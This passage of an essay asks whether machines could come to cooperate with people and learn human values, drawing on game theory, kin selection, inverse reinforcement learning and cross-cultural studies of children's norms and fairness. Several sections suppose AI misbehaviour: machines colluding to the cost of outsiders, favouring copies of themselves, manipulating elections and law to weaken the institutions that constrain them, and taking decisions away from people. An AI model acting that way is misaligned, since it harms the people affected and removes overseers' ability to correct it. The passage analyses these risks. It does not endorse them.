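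Suppose the machine then improves until it does nearly as well without its human partner, earning 2.5 instead of 1 when cooperation breaks down. The threshold rises to 2/2.5, or 0.8, so the partnership has to last five rounds on average. If the machine earns 2.9, the required average rises to 21 rounds. At 3 the threshold reaches 1, and no δ below 1 is enough, because the machine loses nothing when its partner stops cooperating. The human still earns only 1 alone and has as much reason as before to keep cooperating. In this example, the machine has become more self-sufficient without any change in its attitude to people.

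Even when δ is high enough, cooperation is only one possible outcome. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. According to Encyclopedia.com, infinitely many strategies are equilibria of the repeated game. A high enough δ therefore means only that agents could sustain cooperation if they started it.

### A good deal for two can be a bad deal for three

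Now let two machines cooperate with each other in a way that costs an outsider 5 points each time.

| | First agent | Second agent | Outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | −5 | 1 |
| Neither cooperates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Everyone taken together would be better off if the two agents stopped cooperating. But the threshold for sustaining their arrangement is still 0.5, because the outsider's loss doesn't appear in either agent's payoffs. The arrangement would be just as stable if that loss were 500. The pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high are an example, with buyers as the outsiders. More patience, better memory and greater skill at catching cheats would help such agents cooperate, and so would leave buyers worse off.

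Contractarian philosophers have argued for decades about outsiders. In their theories, the parties to a contract must be able to contribute something, or at least threaten trouble, because otherwise the others gain nothing by including them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requirement risks excluding severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills applied this idea to history, arguing that men in effect made a contract to dominate women, and white people made one to dominate everyone else.

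A contractarian can answer that the contracts excluding women and non-white people were irrational. They can cooperate and return benefits, so excluding them wasted gains that everybody could have shared. This reply is reasonable for people with something to offer. But it would fail when humans needed it most, if we came to have little to offer machines.

### Kinship favours other machines

Animals often help relatives that cannot repay them, and a biologist would look to kinship for an explanation. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours a gene for helping when

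rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. For full siblings, r is 0.5. If you have one fewer child because you helped your brother, and he has three more, then c is 1 and rb is 1.5. Since rb is greater than c, the gene for helping spreads. If you give the same help to a first cousin, r is 0.125 and rb is only 0.375, so the gene doesn't spread.

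A human and a program share no genes by descent, so their relatedness, r, is zero. Kin selection would therefore never favour a program's sacrifice for a human, however much the human stood to gain. Exact copies of a program have an r of 1, so in a population where successful programs multiply, selection would favour helping a copy whenever the copy gained more than the helper lost. Kinship could make such programs very generous to one another without giving them any reason to help humans.

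Hamilton's rule describes which inherited traits spread, but a trained machine may acquire its dispositions in another way. Unrelated species can also evolve to get along. Most dogs, for example, are friendly to people because people fed and bred the friendly ones over thousands of years. Developers can similarly keep the programs that treat people well. That protection would weaken if machines, rather than humans, decided which programs get copied.

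### Punishment can keep almost any norm going

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992) gives a reason to doubt that machines would weed out destructive behaviour by policing one another. In its model, members of a group first choose whether to cooperate and then whether to punish, and more successful strategies spread. Some members, called "moralistic", punish both those who break the norm and those who fail to punish.

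For example, eleven agents could sustain a pointless norm of destroying one unit of their own output every round. If one refuses, the other ten each punish it with a loss of half a unit, so it loses five units instead of the one it would have destroyed. Each punisher gives up a tenth of a unit and might prefer to leave the job to others, but then it would be punished too. So every agent obeys and is ready to punish, and the threat of punishment uses up no output as long as nobody disobeys.

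The reasoning does not require the norm to be good for anyone. The calculation would be much the same if the norm were "give one unit to a hospital" or "take electricity from the nearest town" instead of "destroy one unit". Punishment has to be common already for this to work, since a lone punisher can take only half a unit from an offender, who does better to accept that loss than to comply. The norm a group ends up with may therefore depend on how the group started.

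Boyd and Richerson's result has both good and bad implications for people. Machines could maintain a norm of protecting people in this way, even if doing so put the machines at some disadvantage and people could do nothing in return. But the result means we cannot conclude that a norm benefits those it affects just because it has lasted. Competition between groups might eliminate pointless norms, as in Hall's account, but it would do so because those norms weakened the group. Taking electricity from the town might strengthen the group, so competition might not eliminate that norm.

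### What might keep humans in the bargain

The most pessimistic examples above hold the terms of cooperation fixed, but people can renegotiate. In the example where the machine earns 3 alone, its human partner earns 1 alone and together they can produce 6, so cooperation still creates 2 extra points to share. Gauthier's rule for dividing such gains, "minimax relative concession", minimizes the largest proportional sacrifice any party makes. Each could gain at most 2, so each gets half of that, leaving the machine with 4 and the human with 2. On these terms the machine's threshold falls back to (5 − 4)/(5 − 3), or 0.5, while the human's rises to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75. Both could still find it worthwhile to keep cooperating.

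So trade can continue despite a large difference in ability. Economists similarly argue from comparative advantage that even an agent that is better at everything can gain by leaving others the tasks where its lead is smallest. But the human's share shrinks as the machine improves. When the machine can earn 4.5 alone, Gauthier's rule gives the human 1.25, and when it can earn 5, there is no gain from cooperation left to divide.

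Trade also requires the stronger party to leave the weaker one's property alone. If a machine would gain more by taking over a farm than by buying from the farmer, the benefits of trade will not protect the farm. Gauthier adapts a condition from John Locke that is meant to prevent this, under which nobody may bring to the bargain advantages gained by making others worse off. The reason to accept this condition is that people who have been coerced are unlikely to keep the agreement willingly. A machine that didn't need the farmer's agreement could ignore the condition.

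Uncertainty about its future power may give a machine another reason for restraint, since even the strongest machine may become obsolete. Hall discusses a "Meta-Golden Rule" that the writer Vernor Vinge credited to the mathematician I. J. Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." A machine that expected a more powerful successor might want this rule in force before the successor arrived. The reasoning resembles a contractarian argument about disability, that healthy people have reason to support generous care because they might one day need it themselves.

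But being kind to humans would protect the machine only if its successor based its own behaviour on how the machine had behaved, and it might not. A machine also cannot become human, as a healthy person can become disabled, so a narrower rule that protected only outdated machines could serve its interests. Hall also doubts the Meta-Golden Rule, because he thinks its authority rests on a Kantian idea of universal law that is too vague to settle who or what the law covers.

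Reputation could protect humans, even those with no power of their own. *How Can We Trust a Robot?* observes that trust is essential to cooperation, from which everyone can gain. A machine that broke its promises to people might find other machines unwilling to deal with it. This protection depends on the other machines taking the broken promise as a warning about how they might be treated themselves. Machines able to tell humans from machines might not take it that way, just as banks give mortgages to people who eat meat because they don't regard the treatment of pigs as evidence about whether a borrower will repay.

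A machine might also protect humans to secure a third party's cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agreement in which Bob will cooperate with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. Rosko has nothing to bargain with, but the agreement gives Jane a reason to treat him well. If some powerful machines cared about people, they could insist on similar terms from the others. However, Rosko's protection depends on Bob, and people making such agreements may protect only the animals they happen to like, and only when it suits their other interests.

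Law offers the most direct remedy, because it can give outsiders the power to punish that they otherwise lack. Suppose a court makes each of the two agents in the table pay 2.5 points for the damage it does. Each then earns 0.5 by cooperating, less than the 1 it would earn otherwise, so neither has a reason to continue. If the court catches them only one time in ten, the fine must exceed 20 points each to deter them. Competition authorities deal with human cartels this way, and they can do the same with software as long as they can detect the offence and collect the fine.

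Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, doubted that this kind of protection would survive very intelligent machines without further help. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) attributes the long trend towards legal equality to our roughly equal intelligence and to the social values evolution gave us, such as sympathy, gratitude and guilt. The differences in intelligence between people seem large to us, but they are small compared with the abilities we share. Hibbard observed that computers at the time could already match the chess skills that set Garry Kasparov apart from other people, but were far from matching the abilities he shared with everyone.

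Machines much more intelligent than we are would end that rough equality. Hibbard compares a human, who can know about 200 people well, with a machine that knows everyone in the world well. Such a machine could predict and manipulate economies and elections, including those that decide the laws governing machines. It could therefore weaken the institutions that courts and fines depend on.

But equal ability cannot be the whole explanation of equal rights. Most countries protect newborn babies, who can neither contribute nor threaten anyone, largely because adults care about them. This fits the part of Hibbard's account that concerns social values, and it suggests that humans could remain safe among far more capable machines if those machines cared about us. Hibbard does not expect bargaining to make machines care. He points out that we have to accept the competitive motives evolution gave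 us but can design the motives of machines. He proposes giving them the goal of long-term well-being for all humans, and passing laws that require developers to do so.

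## Why behaviour alone does not reveal human values

A machine designed to care about humans, as Hibbard proposed, would still have to learn what they want. Nobody can write this down in full, so some engineers have machines infer it from people's behaviour.

The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine looks for a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, wanted both to model how humans and animals learn and to give machines rewards to act on. They noted that a reward often describes behaviour much more compactly than a list of actions does. For example, a reward for arriving quickly without hitting anything might explain thousands of a driver's small movements. A machine that had learned this reward could plan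 its own route on a new road, where copying the driver's movements would not work.

The machine guesses a reward, calculates how somebody pursuing it would behave, compares this with what the person actually did, and adjusts the guess. The calculation needs some account of how people get from wanting to doing. Many methods assume that people are "noisily rational", which means that they choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of choosing an option a is then proportional to

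exp(β × R(a)),

where R(a) is the option's reward and β measures how reliably the person chooses well.

Suppose β is 1 and Ann values tea 1 point more than coffee. She will choose tea about 73% of the time. A machine that observes her choices can work out the 1-point difference if it knows β. If β were 2, the same 73% would mean that she prefers tea by only half a point. If β were −1, she would tend to choose whatever she liked less, so the same 73% would mean that she prefers coffee.

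### Three explanations for a cup of tea

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into choices and includes every bias and mistake. The machine sees only the choices. For any behaviour and any reward, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward.

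Now suppose that Ann chooses tea over coffee every single morning. At least three explanations fit.

| What Ann wants | How she chooses | What a helpful machine would bring her |
|---|---|---|
| Tea (tea 1, coffee 0) | Takes the option worth most to her | Tea |
| To avoid tea (tea −1, coffee 0) | Takes the option worth least to her | Coffee |
| Nothing in particular (tea 0, coffee 0) | Takes tea out of fixed habit | Either |

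Watching Ann for another thousand mornings won't show which of the three explanations is right, because they all predict tea every time. Changing the situation doesn't help either. Suppose the café keeps raising the price of tea, and Ann switches to coffee once tea costs £5 more. If she wants tea and chooses well, the extra pleasure of tea is worth up to £5 to her. But she would make the same switch if she hated tea, enjoyed losing money and always picked what she would enjoy least. Or she might simply have a habit of ordering tea unless it costs £5 more than coffee.

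The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are easier to deal with. A driver who always takes the same road might like the scenery or just be in a hurry, and closing the road would help to show which. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ enough, the learned reward will carry over to new ones even when the machine can't identify it completely. But such results assume that the machine already has a correct model of how people turn wants into choices.

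Without that knowledge, the machine can't even hedge very well. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the machine does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward it cannot rule out. In Ann's case, a machine that always brings tea might be wrong every day. One that alternates between tea and coffee is certain to be wrong half the time, and no other plan has a better worst case.

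### Why simplicity does not settle it

Hardly anybody would believe that Ann hates tea, but preferring simpler explanations does not reliably rule it out. Scientists usually rely on this preference, known as Occam's razor, to dismiss far-fetched hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. A program that describes Ann as wanting tea and choosing well needs only a couple of extra minus signs to describe her as hating tea and choosing badly. The two explanations are therefore almost equally simple, and which one is slightly simpler can depend on the programming language.

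The explanation from habit is also very simple by this measure. Any complete explanation of Ann has to determine what she does, so a program that contains it can list her actions with little extra code. Adding that she wants nothing takes hardly any more. But the right explanation seems to need a lot of information about which of her choices were mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. A full account of those people's values would have to separate the effect of the number from their desire for the goods.

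The claim that the right explanation is more complex than its rivals is only a conjecture, and I find it the weakest part of the argument. A very complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available. Human behaviour comes from brains that want things and reason imperfectly, so describing the wants and the reasoning might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Even then, an explanation that reversed the signs of both the wants and the reasoning would be nearly as short.

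### Assumptions that help

The machine needs an assumption about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as choosing well. If adults usually get what they want when they choose between two familiar drinks, Ann doesn't hate tea. If people with no preference usually vary their choices, she isn't just following a habit. Her choices alone can't establish either assumption, because every row of the table fits everything she does. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them, although ideas of what is rational vary somewhat between cultures.

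*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still discovering what they like, such as a film fan who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The paper first assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. From this, a machine can learn which option is best, but it generally can't learn how the other options compare. The proof uses someone who always takes the same action, as Ann does. That action might be worth 1 and everything else 0, or all the actions might be worth the same. So if the café runs out of tea, the machine doesn't know whether to bring coffee or nothing.

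The machine can learn more if the person's choices become noisily rational, because the frequency of each poor choice then shows how poor it is. If the person learns quickly enough, the average error in the machine's estimate of the whole reward shrinks towards zero. But the formula divides by β, the person's reliability, so somebody has to tell the machine its value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the noisily rational model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

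In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), a machine watches several people, none of whom chooses perfectly. It receives a limit on how far each person's choices fall short of the best possible, and discards any reward under which someone would have exceeded their limit. If the people's behaviour covers a wide enough range, the remaining rewards can closely match those that fit ideal behaviour, even when nobody comes near the ideal.

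Suppose Ann's limit is 0.2 points. If she wanted to avoid tea, each cup would lose her a full point, so the machine can discard that explanation. If she had no preference, tea would lose her nothing, so the machine cannot rule that out, and Kim and colleagues need further steps to deal with such flat rewards. The limits also have to be correct. If Ann chose as badly as the second row of the table supposes, a limit of 0.2 would make the machine reject the correct explanation.

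Behaviour also depends on beliefs, not only on values. Ann might choose tea because she believes coffee is bad for her heart. If a doctor persuaded her that it wasn't, she could switch to coffee without any change in what she ultimately wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far past behaviour can predict an agent's actions in new situations when we don't know how the agent thinks the world works.

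Looking inside a person's head would show what they value only if we knew what each part of the brain represents, and nobody has worked that out. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want to win the money. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and may think from his confident manner that he has the better cards. If Alice were a program and we knew what each part of it represented, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when they were good or bad.

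A wrong assumption about how people choose can lead a machine to harm them. A system that treats every purchase as a sign of desire could show people manipulative advertisements and conclude that they love what they then buy. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that regards people as irrational might serve their preferences best by taking decisions away from them.

### Getting an "ought" from an "is"

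Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone, and Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of this gap. Boyles (2024), in *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, uses the gap to object to bottom-up moral machines in general, because they learn about morality by collecting facts, such as what people do and what earns a reward. Boyles therefore considers their apparent moral judgements "absent of good moral grounding, if not empty of any ethical value". Facts also don't determine whose values a machine should learn, or how to measure and combine them. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether to include the values of children, psychopaths and animals.

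The objection may undermine a machine's justification for its judgements without showing that the machine will behave badly. A robot that learned its manners in a decent community might return lost wallets without being able to say why it should. Most people couldn't derive their own morals from first principles either. Boyles has also raised the objection against top-down machines, which follow written rules, so it is no reason to trust such rules more than learning.

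But the missing "ought" can make a machine less reliable when it has to go beyond its examples. Many ways of extending the examples to a new case will fit the old ones equally well, just as several explanations fit Ann's tea, and the machine may follow one that people would reject. Bad examples, such as those from a slaveholding society, are a different problem. To keep a machine from learning them faithfully, somebody would have to give it a standard that its examples don't contain.

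### Developers have to take sides

Sharadin (2024) argues in *Morality first?* that developers cannot stay neutral about value. Most developers try to teach machines moral values before other kinds, such as humour, usefulness and truth. Sharadin doubts that values separate so neatly, since who a joke hurts can affect how funny it is. Even a machine that recognised every value correctly could know that a joke was funny, hurtful and politically useful, and still not know whether to tell it. Similarly, people who argue about dodging fares generally agree that it saves money but disagree about whether to do it.

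Sharadin concludes that developers can't be neutral about how to weigh values. They must either make controversial choices themselves or clearly pass those choices to users. This conclusion requires only that values sometimes conflict, so it is much harder to reject than the idea that values can't be learned one kind at a time, which depends on a disputed theory in ethics.

Letting users choose isn't neutral either, because the developer still picks the options and the default setting, and outsiders have no say in what a user chooses. With inverse reinforcement learning, developers have to make a value judgement even earlier, when they decide which actions count as mistakes. If a machine learns from smokers, its developer has to decide whether smoking shows what the smokers want or a failure to do what they want.

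### Asking people what they value

An obvious answer to the tea problem is to ask Ann whether she likes tea. Her reply is behaviour too, so she might always say the opposite of what she means, but it is quite safe to assume that people usually tell the truth about this.

The assumption is less safe for harder questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, some people changed their minds about which of the choices was rational after hearing an argument for one. A machine with both answers would need a further reason to trust one over the other.

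Fine-tuning on people's ratings also relies on what people say they approve of. Sharadin observes that its results can be only as good as the raters' judgement. He contrasts a device that measures how heavy things are with one that can be trained to give any answer about their weight, and thinks training on ratings produces something more like the second.

Language can also supply the missing assumptions. The text that language models learn from is full of remarks that separate what people want from what they do, such as "he kept smoking although he wanted to quit" and "she only laughed to be polite". A model that learns to predict such remarks picks up much of the ordinary understanding behind them, so it is unlikely to conclude that Ann hates tea. This is a good practical reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer starts without that background. The assumptions are still needed,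 but the model gets them from the people who wrote the text, along with their mistakes. How closely such models' moral judgements match people's, and whether the models would act on what they have learned, are separate questions.

### Learning generosity from a cooking game

With suitable assumptions, inverse reinforcement learning can learn something that looks like a moral value. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks made onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen for 60 seconds, and each scored 10 points per soup. In the first round, the participant had onions close to the stove, while the other cook had to walk much further. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two halves,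 but this took time away from making soup. The other cook was secretly a program, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the variation within each group, where the standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21 respectively.

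The researchers extracted 2,958 short sequences of play, each beginning when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. Participants gave the onion away in 476 of these sequences. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment of the game, using 18 numbers that described things such as the cook's position and whether the other cook had an onion. A program then learned to play for that reward. The researchers compared how often the program and the participants reached each situation, and adjusted the reward until the program behaved like the participants. They did this separately for each group.

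The reward for the other cook having an onion was 0.27 in the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 in the White-trained one, on a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1. Oliveira and colleagues then tested the learned rewards in six new kitchen layouts without further training, and the Latino-trained agent valued sharing more in all of them.

They also tested the agents on a different problem, in which an agent with a regular income could repeatedly keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The Latino-trained agent donated more often. But the researchers had translated the rewards by hand, replacing "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and keeping the values of 0.27 and 0.08. The Latino-trained agent therefore got more than three times the reward when another agent had money, so it could be expected to give more away. The test shows that a learned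 value can guide behaviour in a new setting once a person, rather than the machine, has worked out how the old setting corresponds to the new one.

The method also assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people tend to act on their values but make random errors. A participant who never noticed the calls for help would look the same as one who heard them and didn't care. The groups differed in gender as well as culture, since 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants. Participants also lost no money by being generous, because their pay didn't depend on the number of soups.

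The agents may not even have learned a stable value. In the second round, participants played on the disadvantaged side, and a randomly chosen half received help from the program. Those who got help shared about twice as many onions in the third round as in the first, while the others barely changed. The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in the first round, which supplied all the training data. Agents trained on the third round might have learned different values from the same people.

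Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing whether real Latino and White participants would differ in the donation problem as their agents did. They also warn that an agent learning from a community could pick up its prejudices, and propose filters to block discriminatory behaviour. Somebody would have to decide what counts as discrimination, and they could not do so from the community's behaviour alone.

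## How people acquire moral norms, and what differs between cultures

Children face much the same task as a machine that learns its values from a community. Nobody gives them a complete list of rules, yet most of them learn how to behave among the people around them. Human morality has at least three parts. Children begin with dispositions, such as distress at other people's pain and, a little later, concern about what others think of them. They then learn the norms of the place where they live. For the rest of their lives, other people enforce those norms through praise, gossip, anger and punishment. Adult conduct reflects all three, but a machine trained on examples of it may have no such dispositions and face no such enforcement.

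### What children start with

According to *Varieties of Young Children's Prosocial Behavior in Zambia* (Chernyak, Harvey and colleagues, 2018), children help other people reach their goals, comfort them and share with them by their third year, though most of the evidence comes from Western children.

Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, tested 336 children aged 4 to 9 in a German town and in villages in Namibia, Kenya, Bolivia and Argentina. One child watched another of the same age play a game in which a container broke and spilled its marbles, or a box wouldn't open. The watching child already knew how to solve both problems. In every society, children helped with the box at least 75% of the time. They helped less with the marbles, which the other child could easily pick up alone, and older children helped with them less than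 younger ones did. The form of the help differed more between societies. German children explained how to open the box while opening it 34% of the time, compared with 12% or less elsewhere.

Helping in this game required very little sacrifice. Children look less kind when they have to give something up. A review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, describes a baseline of "marked selfishness in early childhood", and in several studies young children shared less than some apes do. Concern for reputation also takes time to develop. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) notes from earlier research that by about age five, children are more likely to be selfish when nobody is watching, while younger children are not very good at managing their reputations.

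So human dispositions make morality easier for children to learn, but they don't make children good. A machine could learn from examples that people comfort a crying child, and do the same in every situation the examples covered. But a person who feels distress at the crying has a reason to help in other situations too.

### Learning the local norm

House and colleagues studied how children come to share the way the adults around them do. They tested 255 adults and 833 children aged 4 to 17 in eight societies, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to city dwellers in Berlin and Phoenix. Each person chose between keeping two rewards and keeping one while giving the other to an anonymous peer. All the adults, and some of the children, first watched a video in which a local adult said that both choices were OK. About 54% of the adults in Phoenix shared, compared with about 20% of the Hadza and of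 the Shuar in Ecuador. Adults were more likely to share if they thought sharing was the correct choice and, whatever their own opinion, if other people in their society thought so.

Children's choices began to match those of local adults at about age 8, and the match became statistically reliable at about 10.

In six of the societies, other children watched a video in which an adult favored one choice. Compared with the neutral video, the odds that a child would share were about four times as high when the adult called sharing right and keeping both rewards wrong, and less than half as high when the adult called sharing wrong. This responsiveness developed in much the same way in all six societies. House and colleagues conclude that people everywhere share a psychology for learning norms, which leads them to behave differently where the norms differ.

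Some of the children may simply have done what an adult seemed to want. House and colleagues raise this possibility for the youngest ones in Berlin and Phoenix. Still, a stranger in a short video could make children either more or less generous. If humans learn norms this way, a machine with a perfect copy of the ability would take on whatever norms surrounded it, good or bad.

Adults may also keep adjusting to local norms. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* describes a study that followed Hadza foragers as they moved between camps. People changed camps often, but the camps still differed in how much their members contributed to a common pool. One explanation is that newcomers adopt the habits of the camp they join. If so, a machine that learned a community's norms only once would lack its members' ability to keep adjusting.

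### Why people keep to norms

Children know what they should do long before they do it. In a study in Boston, children aged 3 and 4 said they should give away about 43% of their stickers but gave away only 13%. By age 7 or 8, children gave as much as they said they should. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020) cites this gap as a reason to study when children start to follow norms, as well as when they learn them.

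Their own experiment, on enforcement, involved 603 children aged 4 to 14 from six societies. Each child received three tokens and was told about another player, who had either shared or kept everything. The child could give up one token to take one away from that player. Children began to give up tokens to punish others in middle childhood, and the pattern was similar across the six societies. Some children had watched a video of an adult recommending that they punish selfish players, while others had watched an adult recommend punishing generous ones. The advice to punish selfishness generally had more influence.

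Boyd and Richerson found that punishment can sustain almost any norm, so it is mildly reassuring that it seems easier to get human children to punish selfishness than generosity. But adults in some societies punish generous people, and machines might not share the children's bias.

Enforcement also makes human conduct harder to learn from. An honest small-town shopkeeper's sales records look the same whether the shopkeeper is acting from conscience or from fear of gossip. Suppose a machine learned from those records and then ran a website whose customers never return or talk to one another. It could not tell from the records whether to stay honest.

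People also enforce norms unevenly. According to *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, people condemned a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. A machine that learned this pattern would give less weight to distant victims, who are often outsiders.

### Can examples alone teach morality?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with some knowledge of what grammars are like, because they hear too few sentences, and too many ungrammatical ones, to work out the grammar of their language from examples alone. Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail's similar argument about morality is known as the poverty of the moral stimulus.

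In *Moral Competence* (1999), Dwyer starts from the fact that young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. They tend to say that if the teacher allowed it, wearing pyjamas to school would be fine but hitting would still be wrong. Parents say "don't do that" in both cases and seldom explain the difference. Dwyer doubts that children could learn the distinction from such commands.

Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) draws on people's judgements about runaway trolleys. Most people think a bystander may divert a trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Most also think that nobody may push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this too would kill one person and save five. Mikhail attributes the difference to unconscious rules that treat harm used as a means as worse than harm that is a side effect. Few people can state these rules,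 and hardly any parents teach them. Since many other rules would fit what children see and hear, Mikhail concludes that something inborn must narrow the choice.

Shaun Nichols replies in *Rational Rules* (2021) that ordinary statistical reasoning can get much more out of the examples than this argument assumes. Suppose a girl is trying to work out a rule about toys on the stairs. On the narrow version, she mustn't put toys there. On the wide version, she also mustn't leave toys there that somebody else has dropped. A scolding for putting a toy on the stairs fits both versions. But if the wide version were the rule, and she broke it equally often in both ways, only about half of her scoldings would be for putting toys there. If all n of her scoldings are for that, the evidence favours the narrow version by

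1 / (1/2)ⁿ = 2ⁿ to 1.

Five scoldings favour it by 32 to 1, and ten by 1,024 to 1. She can infer without being told that she may leave her brother's toys where they are, because she has never been scolded for leaving them there.

Nichols uses this reasoning to explain why many moral rules forbid causing harm but do not equally forbid allowing it. He and his colleagues examined records of adults talking to children and found that corrections overwhelmingly concerned things the children had done. A child who reasoned statistically would therefore infer rules about actions.

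The inference works only if the scoldings are a fair sample of the ways to break the rule. If her parents never notice the toys she leaves lying there, she can't infer anything from their silence. She also has to be considering the right candidate rules already, which requires ideas such as doing, allowing and intending. Nichols can grant that children start with these ideas, so the disagreement is mainly about whether what they start with is specifically moral.

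If Mikhail and Dwyer are right, a machine without the inborn principles could match every example and still go wrong in a new case, so engineers would have to supply the principles in some other way. But their argument depends on how little moral discussion a child hears. A language model trains on far more than any child could encounter, including many philosophers' essays about trolley problems, so it might learn what a child could not. It therefore doesn't follow from their argument that machines can't learn human morality from examples.

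If Nichols is right, a machine could learn our rules with general statistical methods, as long as it considers the right candidate rules and its examples are a fair sample. Internet text may not be a fair sample, because people write more about scandals than about ordinary decency. Nichols's account also explains only how people learn what a rule is, and knowing a rule may not be enough to make them follow it, since the children in Boston knew how many stickers they should give away years before they gave away that many.

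### Fairness in fifteen societies

Moral norms also vary considerably between cultures. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) studied this variation in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other can accept the offer or reject it, in which case both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. University students' offers usually average 40–45% of the sum, and students reject offers of 20% about half the time.

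Until then, nearly all the players in such experiments had been students. Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, where 564 pairs played anonymously, mostly for a day's wages or more. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Quichua and Machiguenga in the Amazon to nearly 60% in the Indonesian village of Lamalera. Responses varied just as much. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although almost half were for 30% or less. The Hadza rejected 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half about as often as low ones. A likely reason is that in much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift creates an obligation to repay it.

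People did not behave as the selfish model predicts in any of the societies. Offers were generally higher where people bought and sold more in markets and where their livelihoods depended more on cooperation. A person's sex, age or wealth did not consistently predict their choices. Some samples were tiny, with ten pairs each among the Kazakhs and the Torguuds of Mongolia, so the exact ranking of societies deserves little weight. But the overall range of offers is far wider than among students in different countries. A machine that had learned fairness from students would expect that half is a normal offer and that people will resent an offer of a fifth, and it would misjudge the Tsimane and the Au in different ways.

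### When intentions matter

Many psychologists thought that all human morality involved judging people by their intentions. Even preschoolers consider intentions when they decide who is nice and who deserves punishment, according to *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*. Judging by intentions is therefore a natural candidate for one of Mikhail's inborn principles.

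In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested how intentions affect moral judgements among 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale and two Western. Participants heard stories about a man who hit someone, took another person's bag, poisoned a village well or ate a forbidden food. In some versions he did it deliberately or had a motive, while in others he did it by accident or had a reason not to do it. Across all the societies, the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-point scale were about five times as high when the act was deliberate or motivated. For theft they were 20 times as high, but for eating the forbidden food they were only 1.5 times as high.

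Societies differed greatly in how much a person's intentions affected moral judgements. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine, and was not significant overall on the Fijian island of Yasawa or among the Himba of southern Africa. Yet people in virtually every society largely excused a man who hit someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. No society accepted as an excuse a man's sincere belief that hitting weak people was good for them.

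In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) later argued against reading these results as a ranking of cultures. They point out that every society considers people's reasons in some situations and ignores them in others. In parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings crop failure and death whether or not the couple knew they were related, but the same people distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose. Western law also punishes some offences, such as speeding, regardless of intent.

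This reinterpretation is more convincing than the idea that some cultures don't care about intentions, and it makes the learner's task harder. To adapt to Yasawa or Madagascar, a machine would have to learn which wrongs people there excuse and for which reasons, rather than just giving less weight to intentions.

### What millions of people told a website

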